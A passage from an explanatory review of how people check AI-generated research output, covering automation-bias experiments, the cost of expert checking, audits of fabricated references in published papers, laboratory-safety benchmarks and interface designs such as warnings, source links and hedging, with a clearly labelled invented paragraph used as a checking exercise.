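| A quarter | 23 | 24 |
| Half | 18 | 20 |
| All | 8 | 12 |

When the expert reads only a quarter, the choice of passages matters more than this overlap. If that quarter contained half of the remaining errors, about 18 would be left instead of 23. It may be better to let the expert choose the passages than to have beginners send whatever they feel unsure about, since those passages may contain few of the errors the beginners failed to notice. An expert can go straight to the hardest step of a proof or to the assumption on which everything else depends.

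The formula also leaves out the correct statements that either checker wrongly rejects. A beginner who raises many false alarms could use up the expert's time on correct statements.

### When two people check the same thing

Two checks can also overlap because each person relies on the other. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person helps against automation errors. The details here come from Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, which appears to describe the same experiment. In it, 144 students flew a simple simulated aircraft, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. An automated aid told them when to respond to gauges and to points on a map, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

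Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 (54%) of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than people working alone. If the members of a pair had checked independently, and either could have stopped an error, pairs should have followed only 29% of the wrong instructions (0.54 × 0.54), or fewer than two of the six. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the study would probably have detected a difference that large.

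The experiment differs from expert checking. Neither student was an expert, and they watched the same screen at the same time. Only one pressed the buttons, while the other also had multiplication problems to do. An expert who reads a finished draft undisturbed is better placed to notice what the first person missed. The study shows that adding a second person does not automatically add a second independent check, but it can't be used to estimate x.

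People may also make less effort when they share a task. In an earlier study cited in Skitka's report, people trying to spot brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Similarly, a student in a research group may check a draft less carefully because the supervisor will read it, and the supervisor may read it quickly because the student has checked it. If this lowered the student's detection rate in the illustration from 30% to 20% and the supervisor's from 70% to 60%, together they would miss about 13 errors, even if their checks were independent. The supervisor working alone at full effort would have missed 12.

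### Expert time

The more output there is, the smaller the share an expert can read. Schwartz says he would also have checked every step of a new student's first project, but that no student would have given him a complete draft after three days.

First Proof gives a rough idea of how much specialist time checking takes. Thirty specialists met for two days to grade 39 solutions, each at most 12 pages long. That is up to 60 working days, or about a day and a half per solution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced its ten solutions for $117, and nine of them took less than six hours in total. At the average rate, grading those ten would take about 15 days of specialists' time, and only five passed.

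Two days was fast by mathematical standards. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that a typical proof takes half a year or more to review, and that First Proof paid its graders. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading such solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task". The need for expert review also limited Kirgis and colleagues, who could study only two papers because each review took days and needed an expert on the exact question.

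In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts. At First Proof's rate, grading them all would take about 1,100 working days, or more than seven weeks for 30 specialists working full time. This is a rough estimate, because the manuscripts may be longer or shorter than First Proof's solutions, and a computer can check any proof written in a suitable formal language. Thirty specialists would also be unlikely to cover all the subjects, since First Proof needed three for each of its ten problems.

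When output grows and expert time does not, residual errors can grow faster than the output. Suppose the expert in the illustration has just enough time to read everything, which leaves about 8 errors. If a model now produces ten times as much text with the same error rate, it makes 400 errors, and the expert can read only a tenth of the text. By the formula, about 260 errors then remain, roughly 31 times as many as before, because most of the text gets only the beginner's check.

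A model with a tenth of the error rate would help, because the larger output would again contain only 40 errors. But the expert could still read only a tenth of the text, so about 26 errors would remain instead of 8. To get back to 8 without more expert time, the beginner would have to catch nearly 80% of the errors instead of 30%.

Experts are needed to repair errors as well as find them. One First Proof referee thought a solution to a problem about operator algebras took the right approach but was barely understandable outside a small group of specialists. The referee estimated that one of those specialists would need two days to a week to repair it.

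## What has unchecked output done in published research and in the laboratory?

Errors that no one catches can end up in published papers, where most kinds are hard to count. Fabricated references are easier to count because a program can search for millions of cited titles and list those that don't exist. Such audits show that fabricated references have become much more common since 2023, although most papers still contain none. There is much less evidence that they have caused harm. Some have reportedly reached reviews that inform medical care, but the researchers who found them have not identified a patient who was injured as a result.

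The audits count only the faulty references that remained after the authors, and usually editors and reviewers, had a chance to remove them. Nobody knows how many they removed, so the audits can't show what share the authors caught.

### Fabricated references in biomedical papers

Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, became interested in false citations after one appeared in his own work. He told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, an interview for a Chinese newspaper, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary. He knew that models invent references, so he checked every citation, but a journal editor still found a false one that the chatbot had added.

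Topaz and his colleagues then audited 2.47 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research, and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. The papers dated from January 2023 to February 2026 and contained about 126 million references. According to the medical magazine Practical Neurology, the team kept only the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, the number the PubMed database gives each paper it lists.

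According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the program retrieved the record for each reference's identifier and compared it with the details in the reference. When the two didn't match, it filtered out likely false alarms, then searched for the cited work in PubMed, Google Scholar and two other databases. It recorded a wrong identifier if it found the work and a fabricated reference if no database contained it.

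It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About 91% of these papers contained only one or two, but a 2025 paper on a surgical technique had 18 among the 30 references that the program could check. The rate rose from about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026.

About 91% of the references that the program flagged were fabricated, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 may be real. False alarms probably don't explain the rise, because the team used the same program for every year. The team did not measure how many fabricated references the program missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, called the findings serious but told Retraction Watch that the letter left out considerable detail about its methods (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*).

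The audit can't show how each reference came about. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first popular chatbots would have reached the archive. But CIDRAP also reports signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or poor manuscripts. For instance, the same two people were core authors of 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria. Buying or selling such a paper is different from missing an error through carelessness, as a student might.

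The team published a second audit in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, in October 2026. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), a reprint of Columbia's press release, describes the audit, which covered 500,000 papers in science, engineering and computing. The program examined 21.6 million references that had a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, and classified 1,135 of them, in 619 papers, as fabricated. Two experts reviewed 400 of the flagged references and confirmed 85.8%.

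| Period | Biomedical papers affected | Science, engineering and computing papers affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 1 in 650 |
| Start of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 1 in 435 |

The last row covers seven weeks for the biomedical papers and three months for the others. In the second audit, 27 papers contained more than a third of all the fabricated references. A few very bad papers can therefore raise the total sharply, so the share of papers affected is a better guide to how many authors leave such errors in.

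### How few papers were corrected

Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when Topaz's team finished the biomedical audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. Some of those papers were only weeks old, which left publishers little time to act, but many dated from 2025 or earlier. Journals had retracted two of the 619 affected papers in the second audit.

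李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault is it?"), describe three retractions that came between two and nine months after publication. One was a commentary in *PNAS*. Its authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed identifiers into formatted references and did not check the result. Most of the dozen or so references in the published article matched nothing in public databases. Apparently the authors knew which papers they wanted to cite, and the errors came from a step that seemed purely clerical.

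Another was a paper on fertility in Hong Kong, with a doctoral student as first author and a professor as corresponding author. The third, in a journal of medical ethics, was by an American high-school student with no co-authors. The student had used a model to find and understand sources. The journal also found evidence that someone had manipulated the peer review, so the case is little evidence of what ordinary reviewers would have missed.

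### A much larger estimate

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the total number of non-existent references rather than identify each one. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, drawn from PubMed Central and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers share papers before peer review.

Their program looked up every title in an index built from two large databases. It used a small language model to discard entries that were not academic references, cleaned up the remaining titles and tried again. Finally, it searched Google Scholar for whatever was left.

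Some real references always fail such a search. Their share was fairly stable until late 2022, so the team treated it as the normal failure rate and counted only the excess. For example, if 1% of references had failed before ChatGPT and 1.3% afterwards, the team would attribute the extra 0.3 percentage points to language models.

By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 non-existent references in 2025, assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year.

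They also measured how many of these references remained after later checks. Moderators at arXiv let through an estimated 78.8%. arXiv has since introduced sanctions for AI-related errors (The Decoder). The team then followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the non-existent references were still there after peer review, editing and the authors' own revisions.

Topaz's group found that fabricated references in medical papers were about twice as common in preprints as in peer-reviewed articles, at 37.2 and 16.4 per 10,000. That comparison involves different papers, though, and journals may reject many of the worst ones. Following the same paper from preprint to publication is a better test of whether anyone corrects its references.

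A false reference can also become harder to catch once it is published. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of these entries match no real publication. A newcomer who searches for a title and finds such an entry may conclude that the work exists.

### Why the totals differ

Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central had 8,140 non-existent references in August 2025, about twice as many as Topaz's team found there in more than three years. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of the August total, so the three preprint repositories can't explain the gap.

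The identifiers probably explain much of it. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed number of its own, so Topaz's program could find an invented reference only if the reference carried another paper's number. The program skipped the 23% of references that had no number, which presumably include many of the invented ones. The second audit has the same limitation, because it covered only references with a DOI.

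Zhao's method can also overestimate, because the estimate would rise with anything else that has made real references harder to find since 2022, such as more citations of recent papers that the databases have not yet added. But the team got similar results when they varied the method, and the excess was larger in papers whose wording showed signs of a language model. Indexing problems alone would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

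The method also misses some invented references. The program accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so a false reference could pass as real if other authors had copied it. Topaz's count is therefore best read as a minimum. Zhao's figure is probably nearer the true total, but it is much less certain, and a journal can't use it to find which references to correct.

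Neither team looked for unsupported claims, which Zhao and colleagues consider more common and harder to detect. Faulty citations also existed long before language models. CIDRAP quotes the *Lancet* authors as saying that about one in four references in medical journal articles contains an error. But a fabricated reference, unlike a wrong page number, shows that a paper's authors cannot have read the work they cite.

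### Why less experienced authors leave more of them

Zhao and colleagues compared papers that contained non-existent references with papers from the same field and time that did not. They counted each last author's publications up to 2022, before chatbots could have had much effect on the number. Last authors on the affected papers had published 27.4% fewer papers than the comparison group in PubMed Central, and between 62% and 73% fewer in the other repositories. Rates of non-existent references were also much higher for people writing alone or in small teams than for large teams.

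Someone with few publications isn't necessarily a beginner, since an engineer in industry may have published little in a long career. The last author of a laboratory paper is often the most senior, but position doesn't indicate seniority in fields that list authors alphabetically. The team found the same pattern at other positions in the author list, which makes it more likely that inexperience in publishing matters.

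Matching papers by field and date rules out some explanations, such as that newer authors tend to work in fields where AI use is common. It does not show whether newer authors check less well, use models more or have less supervision. Zhao's team suggest that younger people adopt new tools more readily, and that people who know less of the literature find it harder to recognise a false reference. In their main text, they mention no control for how much each author used a model or whether a supervisor read the draft.

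We can't settle this from the published papers alone. Suppose one in five references that a model suggests is invented, and the author checks them before a colleague reads the paper.

| Author | Suggested references used | Invented ones | Author catches | Colleague catches | Left in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 10 | 2 | 80% | 50% | 0.2 |
| Uses the model more | 20 | 4 | 80% | 50% | 0.4 |
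| Checks less well | 10 | 2 | 60% | 50% | 0.4 |
| Has no colleague to check | 10 | 2 | 80% | None | 0.4 |

Each of the last three authors leaves twice as many false references as the first. An audit would show no difference among these three, but they need different help. The third would benefit most from better training in checking, while the fourth needs another reader.

By 2025, the output of researchers with affected papers had grown 1.3 times (PubMed Central) to 3.1 times (SSRN) as much as the comparison group's. This fits heavier use of models, and it would leave less time to check each paper. But people who had published little by 2022 included students at the start of their careers, whose output would normally have grown quickly.

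Small teams may have a higher rate because fewer people read each draft. Large teams may also have more members who know the literature, or may divide the writing so that fewer references come from a model. The retracted Hong Kong paper had a senior co-author, so having one does not guarantee that false references are caught. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing junior and senior authors who used models equally heavily, and recording how many false references each removed before submission.

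### From a false reference to a clinical guideline

Doctors often follow clinical guidelines that rely on systematic reviews, which gather and assess the studies on a medical question. Topaz told 林 that systematic reviews in turn draw on other reviews, so an error in one can spread to later reviews and to guidelines. In his team's biomedical audit, the rate of fabrication was 16.7 per 10,000 for reviews and 10.6 per 10,000 for other papers. Reviews have longer reference lists, though. If they cite about 57% more works than other papers, that alone would account for the difference, even if their authors were just as careful.

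A properly conducted systematic review should stop an invented study, because reviewers have to obtain each study and extract its results. A false reference attached to a passing statement can spread more easily. Suppose a review states that a drug is safe for people with kidney disease and cites a study that doesn't exist. Another author repeats the statement and cites the review. A guideline panel that finds both papers will see two real publications that agree, and may never come across the invented study behind them.

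Researchers have reported the first part of this route but not the last. According to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the audit's authors works, some of the fabricated references already appear in other articles and in systematic reviews that inform medical care. The university doesn't name these reviews or say whether the fabricated references changed their conclusions.

Beyond that point, the claims are about what could happen. Topaz warned in CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* that doctors could be choosing treatments based on studies that never existed. Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) say in *Citation integrity in the AI era* that fabricated or unsupported citations may distort estimates of risk and clinical recommendations. Neither warning includes an example of a guideline that gave different advice because of a false reference,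 or of a patient who was harmed. Such a case would be hard to trace, because the doctor would have to work back from the treatment to the guideline and then through several papers. The lack of a named victim is therefore only weak evidence that there are none.

Topaz told CBS News that authors may write down something they believe and then ask a model for a source. If the model gives a false reference, the statement may well be right, but the reader has no evidence for it.

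Experts disagree about what should happen to a paper that contains a fabricated reference. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argued in a commentary on the *Lancet* audit that journals should retract any such paper. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction may be enough when one or two fabricated references are incidental to the findings. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* reserves the charge of misconduct for cases in which citations function as data. The studies in a systematic review are an example, because an invented study could change the result.

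Topaz's group is now screening up to 12 million medical papers, and experts will grade how much several hundred of the fabricated references affect the papers that cite them. Those grades should give a better idea of the danger than another count of fabricated references would.

### Wrong advice in the laboratory

In a laboratory, a student can act on a model's wrong answer within minutes, before anyone else has seen it, whereas a false reference may take years to influence a patient's treatment, if it ever does. In *LabSafety Bench*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested how often models make errors on laboratory safety questions. Their latest published results cover 19 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have replaced these and may do better.

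On multiple-choice questions without pictures, the best model, GPT-4o, got 86.55% right. The team also wrote 404 descriptions of realistic laboratory situations and asked the models to identify the hazards. The best score on this test was 67.85%. The models averaged 70.31% on common hazards but only 52.91% on the dangers of improper operation. A beginner is probably more likely than an experienced researcher to operate equipment improperly, and so has a greater need for the advice the models most often left out.

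These are mostly errors of omission, which are hard for a newcomer to notice. Zhou and colleagues found that models tended to focus on a few hazards that seemed serious and neglect others. GPT-4o-mini, a small model that wrote longer lists than the other models, scored highest. When the team limited every model to the same number of hazards, the larger GPT-4o did better. A long list may cover more of the real dangers, but its length doesn't show that the model understands the situation.

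The models also made logical errors. When asked which pair of chemicals would be more toxic together than their separate effects would suggest, GPT-4o chose benzene and carbon tetrachloride, on the grounds that both are toxic to the liver. But the effects of two similar poisons may only add together, as these do. The correct answer was alcohol and chlorinated solvents. Confirming that both of GPT-4o's chemicals harm the liver would not expose the error.

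Some students could act on such advice. In a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame, more than 10% said they regularly used language models for experimental design and details, and more than 30% rated their trust in the models' suggestions at 3 or higher out of 5. The benchmark scores measure how often models are wrong, but not how many of the errors these students would notice or how many would lead to an accident. Zhou's team cite a 2023 explosion at a laboratory in India as an illustration, but that accident mainly involved conventional risks.

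In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the web, and 76 to use the web alone. Participants worked on a series of biology tasks in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, without human guidance. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

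A difference of one person could easily be due to chance. Because only nine people succeeded, the trial can't rule out a fairly large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with models runs from about a quarter of the rate without them to about 2.6 times that rate.

Hong and colleagues measured success at the tasks, not how many of the models' errors participants detected. Participants who failed may have followed wrong advice, rejected good advice or made a mistake with their hands, while those who succeeded may have caught several errors or received none. Unlike a false reference in a finished paper, a failed experiment at least alerts a beginner that something went wrong, but it doesn't show whether the model or the beginner was at fault. To measure checking, a trial would have to record each wrong suggestion and whether the participant noticed it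 before acting on it.

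## Which checking habits and interface designs reduce missed errors?

Linked sources have the best evidence of helping people tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, but people in the main experiment still accepted about seven in ten of the wrong answers that came with links. Warnings and stated uncertainty can also lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, but often only by making them more distrustful, so they reject more correct answers too. Nearly all of this evidence comes from students and paid online participants, not from researchers checking their own work.

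### Shorter answers

In a follow-up to their experiment with statistics learners, published in April 2026, Li and colleagues changed how the chatbot wrote. Learners who used a less wordy chatbot were better at detecting errors that involved logical fallacies, but they were no more likely to consult other resources.

This makes sense because readers find fallacies by comparing statements, and a shorter answer has fewer to compare. A shorter answer doesn't make it easier to catch a fabricated reference or a wrong number, because the reader has to look those up. The result also fits the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, in which longer explanations made answers more persuasive without helping people judge them.

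But an answer can be too short to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults difficult factual questions with two possible answers, along with a model's reply. Half of the replies were wrong, and some came with an explanation. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the model wrote that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half.

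People accepted the wrong answer 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. The contradictions occurred in only three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons. Still, readers who saw only a "yes" would have had no figures to compare. When a correct answer had no links, 71% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if there was no explanation, compared with 28% if there was one.

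A researcher could therefore ask for a short answer that keeps the steps of the argument and leaves out the background, though this format still needs testing.

### Stated uncertainty

Another version of Li's chatbot expressed uncertainty in every reply. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong responses, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Li and colleagues concluded that such expressions of uncertainty need to be more credible, and that designers need to keep learners engaged even when they stop using the chatbot.

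A chatbot that always sounds unsure gives no clue about which answers to doubt. In general, the odds that a hedged answer is wrong are

odds that any answer is wrong × (share of wrong answers hedged ÷ share of right answers hedged).

Suppose 10 out of 100 answers are wrong. If the model hedges 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, it hedges 6 wrong answers and 18 right ones, so 25% of the hedged answers are wrong. If the model hedges every answer, that share is 10%, the same as for all answers. People may then accept fewer wrong answers, but only because they accept fewer answers overall.

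Hedging only uncertain answers would be more useful, but *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models of the time systematically failed to convey their uncertainty. Newer models may do better.

Some designs show uncertainty by colouring words instead. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared this with two other designs in an experiment with 400 online participants. Each participant answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had chosen the advice so that about half was good and half was bad.

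One group saw plain advice. A second saw the advice with words highlighted in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. A third group saw a warning under the advice, and a fourth saw reasoning that led towards an answer without stating it. The table covers the logic questions on which the advice contradicted a participant's first answer. The last column gives sensitivity, which is calculated from the other two columns and is zero for guessing.

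| Form of advice | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 34% | 0.3 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 0.4 |
| Warning added | 56% | 29% | 0.7 |
| Final answer left out | 63% | 42% | 0.5 |

Highlighting made people reject much more of the wrong advice, but they also rejected more of the right advice, so their judgment hardly improved. The increase in rejected right advice could be due to chance. The colours show how predictable each word was, not how likely the statement is to be true. A model may give "large" and "substantial" similar probabilities in a true sentence, or give high probability to each word of a common misconception. Participants who saw the highlighting also took longer over the advice and rated it less accurate and less helpful than plain advice.

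### Warnings

The warning in this experiment reminded people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. On the logic questions, it was the only design that significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice. It also added very little time. None of the designs significantly improved this balance on the bean-jar task. The evidence is limited because there were only two logic questions and the researchers tested three designs on two tasks.

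A trial in a real course gives similarly weak support. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave students in a Canadian university database course a GPT-4 tutor for an assignment, which 199 of them completed. Only some students saw replies that ended with a reminder to check the information. The students first answered one difficult question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help.

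The tutor often explained this question badly, and students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 after using it. Their confidence still rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Students who saw warnings lost 0.05 marks, compared with 0.14 for those who didn't (p = 0.06). The students who saw warnings also changed slightly fewer parts of their answer, 1.04 compared with 1.26, though chance could easily explain that difference.

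According to the paper's discussion, warnings improved performance, but marks fell in both groups. The warnings may have reduced the loss, and the smaller number of changes is consistent with students relying less on the tutor. Because the tutor was often wrong on this question, students could do better by ignoring it. The trial therefore can't show whether warnings helped them recognise bad advice or just made them more reluctant to take any.

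Warnings take almost no effort to add, but both teams expect them to lose their effect as people get used to them. Some students also didn't want to be responsible for errors. One hoped for a guarantee that any mistakes "are on [LLM Tutor] and not on me".

### Links to sources

A link lets the reader check an answer against another source. Kim and colleagues' experiment also varied whether a reply included three links. All the linked pages were real and relevant, and most of their information was accurate.

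| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% | −0.3 |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% | −0.2 |
| Links | 32% | 27% | 0.2 |
| Explanation and links | 23% | 20% | 0.1 |

Links alone improved people's judgment, leading them to reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones. Explanations made them accept more of both. The negative values mean that people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. This happened because the researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Even with links, people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed close to chance.

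One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When people opened one, they rejected 37% of wrong answers and 18% of right ones. When they had links but opened none, they rejected 24% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones. Participants chose whether to open links, so part of the difference may be because more careful people were more likely to open them. Tasks in which people opened a link took about two minutes, compared with one minute for the others.

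Most people who opened a link still accepted the wrong answer. Some presumably didn't find the sentence that would have settled the question. Ordinary chatbot links would probably help less than these did, because they often lead to pages that don't support the model's claims, and such passages misled even some of the physicians Chanda and colleagues tested. Links can also increase undeserved confidence. When the model's answer was wrong and had no explanation, links raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7.

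In this experiment, people who saw links without the explanation caught slightly more errors than people who saw both, but they also wrongly rejected more correct claims. At the same rates, in a review of 1,000 claims with 50 errors, people with links alone would miss about 34 errors and wrongly reject about 253 correct claims. People with both would miss about 38 errors and wrongly reject about 191 correct claims.

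Opening the links before reading the explanation might preserve some of the benefits of both. Kim and colleagues suggest that designers place sources above explanations to encourage this, but they did not test this suggestion.

### Answering before seeing the model's answer

People who work out their own answer first can compare it with the model's, and a conflict gives them a reason to check. Xu's experiments provide some support for this habit, since physicians deferred less when they judged first.

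Everyone in the LSAT experiment and the database course answered first, so neither study can show how much difference this made. But both show that answering first is not enough by itself. In the LSAT experiment, participants followed plain advice 56% of the time when it was wrong and contradicted their own answer to a logic question. Many of those first answers were also wrong, since participants got only 36% right on their own. The database students still lost marks after using the tutor.

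Comparing the model's answer with one's own helps newcomers least, because their answers will often differ from the model's even when the model is right.

Newcomers can write down what they expect a source to show before they open it. To check a model's claim that a treatment reduces deaths, for example, they can decide in advance to look for the number of deaths in each group. This takes a minute or two and makes it harder to accept a page merely because it discusses the right treatment. The precaution is reasonable, but its effect on missed errors is unknown.

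### When the model asks the questions

Many chatbots now ask clarifying questions before they answer, which can make the answers more useful but may also make people less careful. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 online participants who each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip.

A brief listed three requirements for each decision, and the assistant's answer had a paragraph on each requirement. Each participant saw three answers, two of which contained a planted error that broke one requirement, such as a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the brief allowed only one week. Participants could find these errors by comparing the answer with the brief, without special knowledge. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences.

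Participants named the planted error in 38% of faulty answers when the assistant had asked no questions and in 30% when it had, but the difference was not significant. Participants who had answered questions named 23% of the errors in parts of the decision the assistant had asked about, compared with 37% of the errors elsewhere, a significant difference.

Clarifying questions also made people more willing to use an answer unchanged. Acceptance rose from 61% to 76% for correct answers and from 39% to 52% for faulty ones. The gap barely changed, so people were no better at telling correct answers from faulty ones. Some requests for changes reflected personal taste, so not all of them count as false rejections. Average reading time fell from 81 to 55 seconds, and participants felt less need to double-check.

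Zheng and colleagues suggest that a topic feels settled to users once the assistant has asked about it and followed their preference. The experiment combined the two, so it can't separate their effects. In research, a model might ask whether a review should cover adults or children, then cover the right age group but give the wrong dose. After answering such questions, a researcher should check the model's answer against each of the original requirements.

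Vague suspicion rarely stopped participants from accepting a faulty paragraph. At the end, the team explained each planted error and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants had accepted the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they said they had noticed the error, 90% where they had only suspected a problem, and 92% where they had noticed nothing. Because they answered after hearing the explanation, some may have overstated what they had noticed. Even so, a researcher who feels uneasy about a passage should probably write down exactly what might be wrong and look it up.

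Participants wrote false complaints about broken requirements in only about 1% of trials. Factual errors were harder to find than broken requirements. In a pilot study with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement, but only one identified a statement that contradicted the linked source.

### Questions that make the user reason

Asking people a question about an answer can help them notice its errors. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2023) in which an AI system turned its explanations into questions. People became better at recognising flawed claims, which suggests better judgment and not just more distrust. For a medical claim, such a question might be "Does patients' improvement after the treatment show that the treatment caused it?"

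Other designs, known as cognitive forcing, slow users down or hold back the recommendation so that users have to think before accepting an answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary of that research, the designs can reduce overreliance, but people like them less.

The LSAT and bean-jar experiment included a design of this kind for the jars. Bo, Wan and Anderson removed the last step of the model's calculation, so participants had to work out the estimate themselves. When the advice was worse than their own first guess, they did not move towards it 43% of the time, compared with 15% for people who saw plain advice. But they also did not move towards it more often when it was better than their guess, 33% compared with 9%. Sensitivity was about 0.3 in both groups, so in this case the design made people rely less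 on the model without improving their judgment.

The incomplete advice also took more time. Participants spent nearly twice as long on it as others spent on the plain version, relative to the time each had spent on a first guess. Some may have ignored the advice because finishing the calculation was too much trouble, which would explain why they rejected so much good advice along with the bad.

People can also avoid such questions. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, examined 9,490 chats from tests of AI tutors and from real use. Real students followed a tutor's guided steps much less than the tests assumed, and could get around them by rephrasing a request or asking more directly. Neagu and colleagues argue that this need not harm learning, since students have their own goals. But it means that a prompt to think will often not work on someone who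 wants a quick answer.

### Checking a paragraph step by step

The following paragraph is an invented example of what a model might write for a researcher new to this subject. It contains a fabricated reference, an unsupported claim and a logical error.

Warnings make students better at judging a chatbot's answers. In a classroom trial completed by 199 students, Bo, Kumar and colleagues found that students who saw warnings scored higher after using a chatbot than before. They also changed fewer parts of their answers than students who saw no warnings. Halvorsen and Adeyinka found the same in "Cautionary Notices and Error Detection in Tutoring Chatbots" (*Journal of Applied Learning Systems*, 2023).

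The opening sentence depends on the other three, so it makes sense to check it last. The quickest check is to search for both references. The classroom trial exists, and the number of students is right. The article by Halvorsen and Adeyinka was made up for this example, so a search for its exact title should find nothing. Databases have gaps, so the researcher should also search for the authors' names and check the journal's own list of articles, which a beginner can do. If nothing turns up, the sentence citing the article has no usable source and should be removed.

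Next, the researcher opens the real paper to see whether marks rose. A search for "improved" leads to the sentence in the discussion about better performance, which appears to confirm the claim. But the results section shows that marks fell by 0.05 among students who saw warnings and by 0.14 among the others. A beginner can see from the minus signs that neither group did better after using the chatbot. The paper therefore doesn't support the claim in the model's paragraph, even though it exists and contains a sentence that sounds similar.

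Deciding whether the warnings reduced the loss is harder. The reported p-value of 0.06 means that, if warnings had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant only at 5% or less. A beginner can look up what a p-value means, but may need someone with statistical training to judge whether the test suits the data and how much weight the result deserves.

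The third sentence starts from a true premise, since students who saw warnings did change fewer parts of their answers on average. The researcher can test the reasoning by looking for a case where the premise is true but the conclusion is false. A student who distrusted everything the chatbot wrote would change nothing, yet would be no better at telling good advice from bad. The conclusion therefore does not follow. A beginner can find this counterexample without knowing statistics, but only if they stop at the word "so" and check the inference.

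Inexperienced researchers may need help deciding what to do next. An expert would ask how often students rejected good advice, because the number of changes doesn't measure that. The expert would also notice that the difference in the number of changes could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19), a figure the model's paragraph leaves out.

After these checks, little of the paragraph is left:

In a classroom trial completed by 199 students, marks fell after students used a chatbot. They fell less among students who saw warnings, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial does not show whether warnings helped students tell good advice from bad.

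The beginner can write this version alone but can't tell whether it omits a better study, such as the experiment with logic questions and bean jars, which found an improvement on only one of the two tasks. They could ask an expert which other trials have measured both how often people reject good advice and how often they reject bad advice. Answering that would take the expert much less work than checking the whole paragraph.

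## Can software or a second model stand in for a missing expert?

Software can replace an expert for a few narrow checks, such as whether a cited paper exists or whether each step of a formal proof is valid. A second language model can comment on almost anything. The best systems found more than half of the known errors in some recent tests but fewer than half in others, and many of the errors they reported were not real. These systems are therefore most useful to beginners who can work out for themselves whether a reported error is real.

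### Reference checkers

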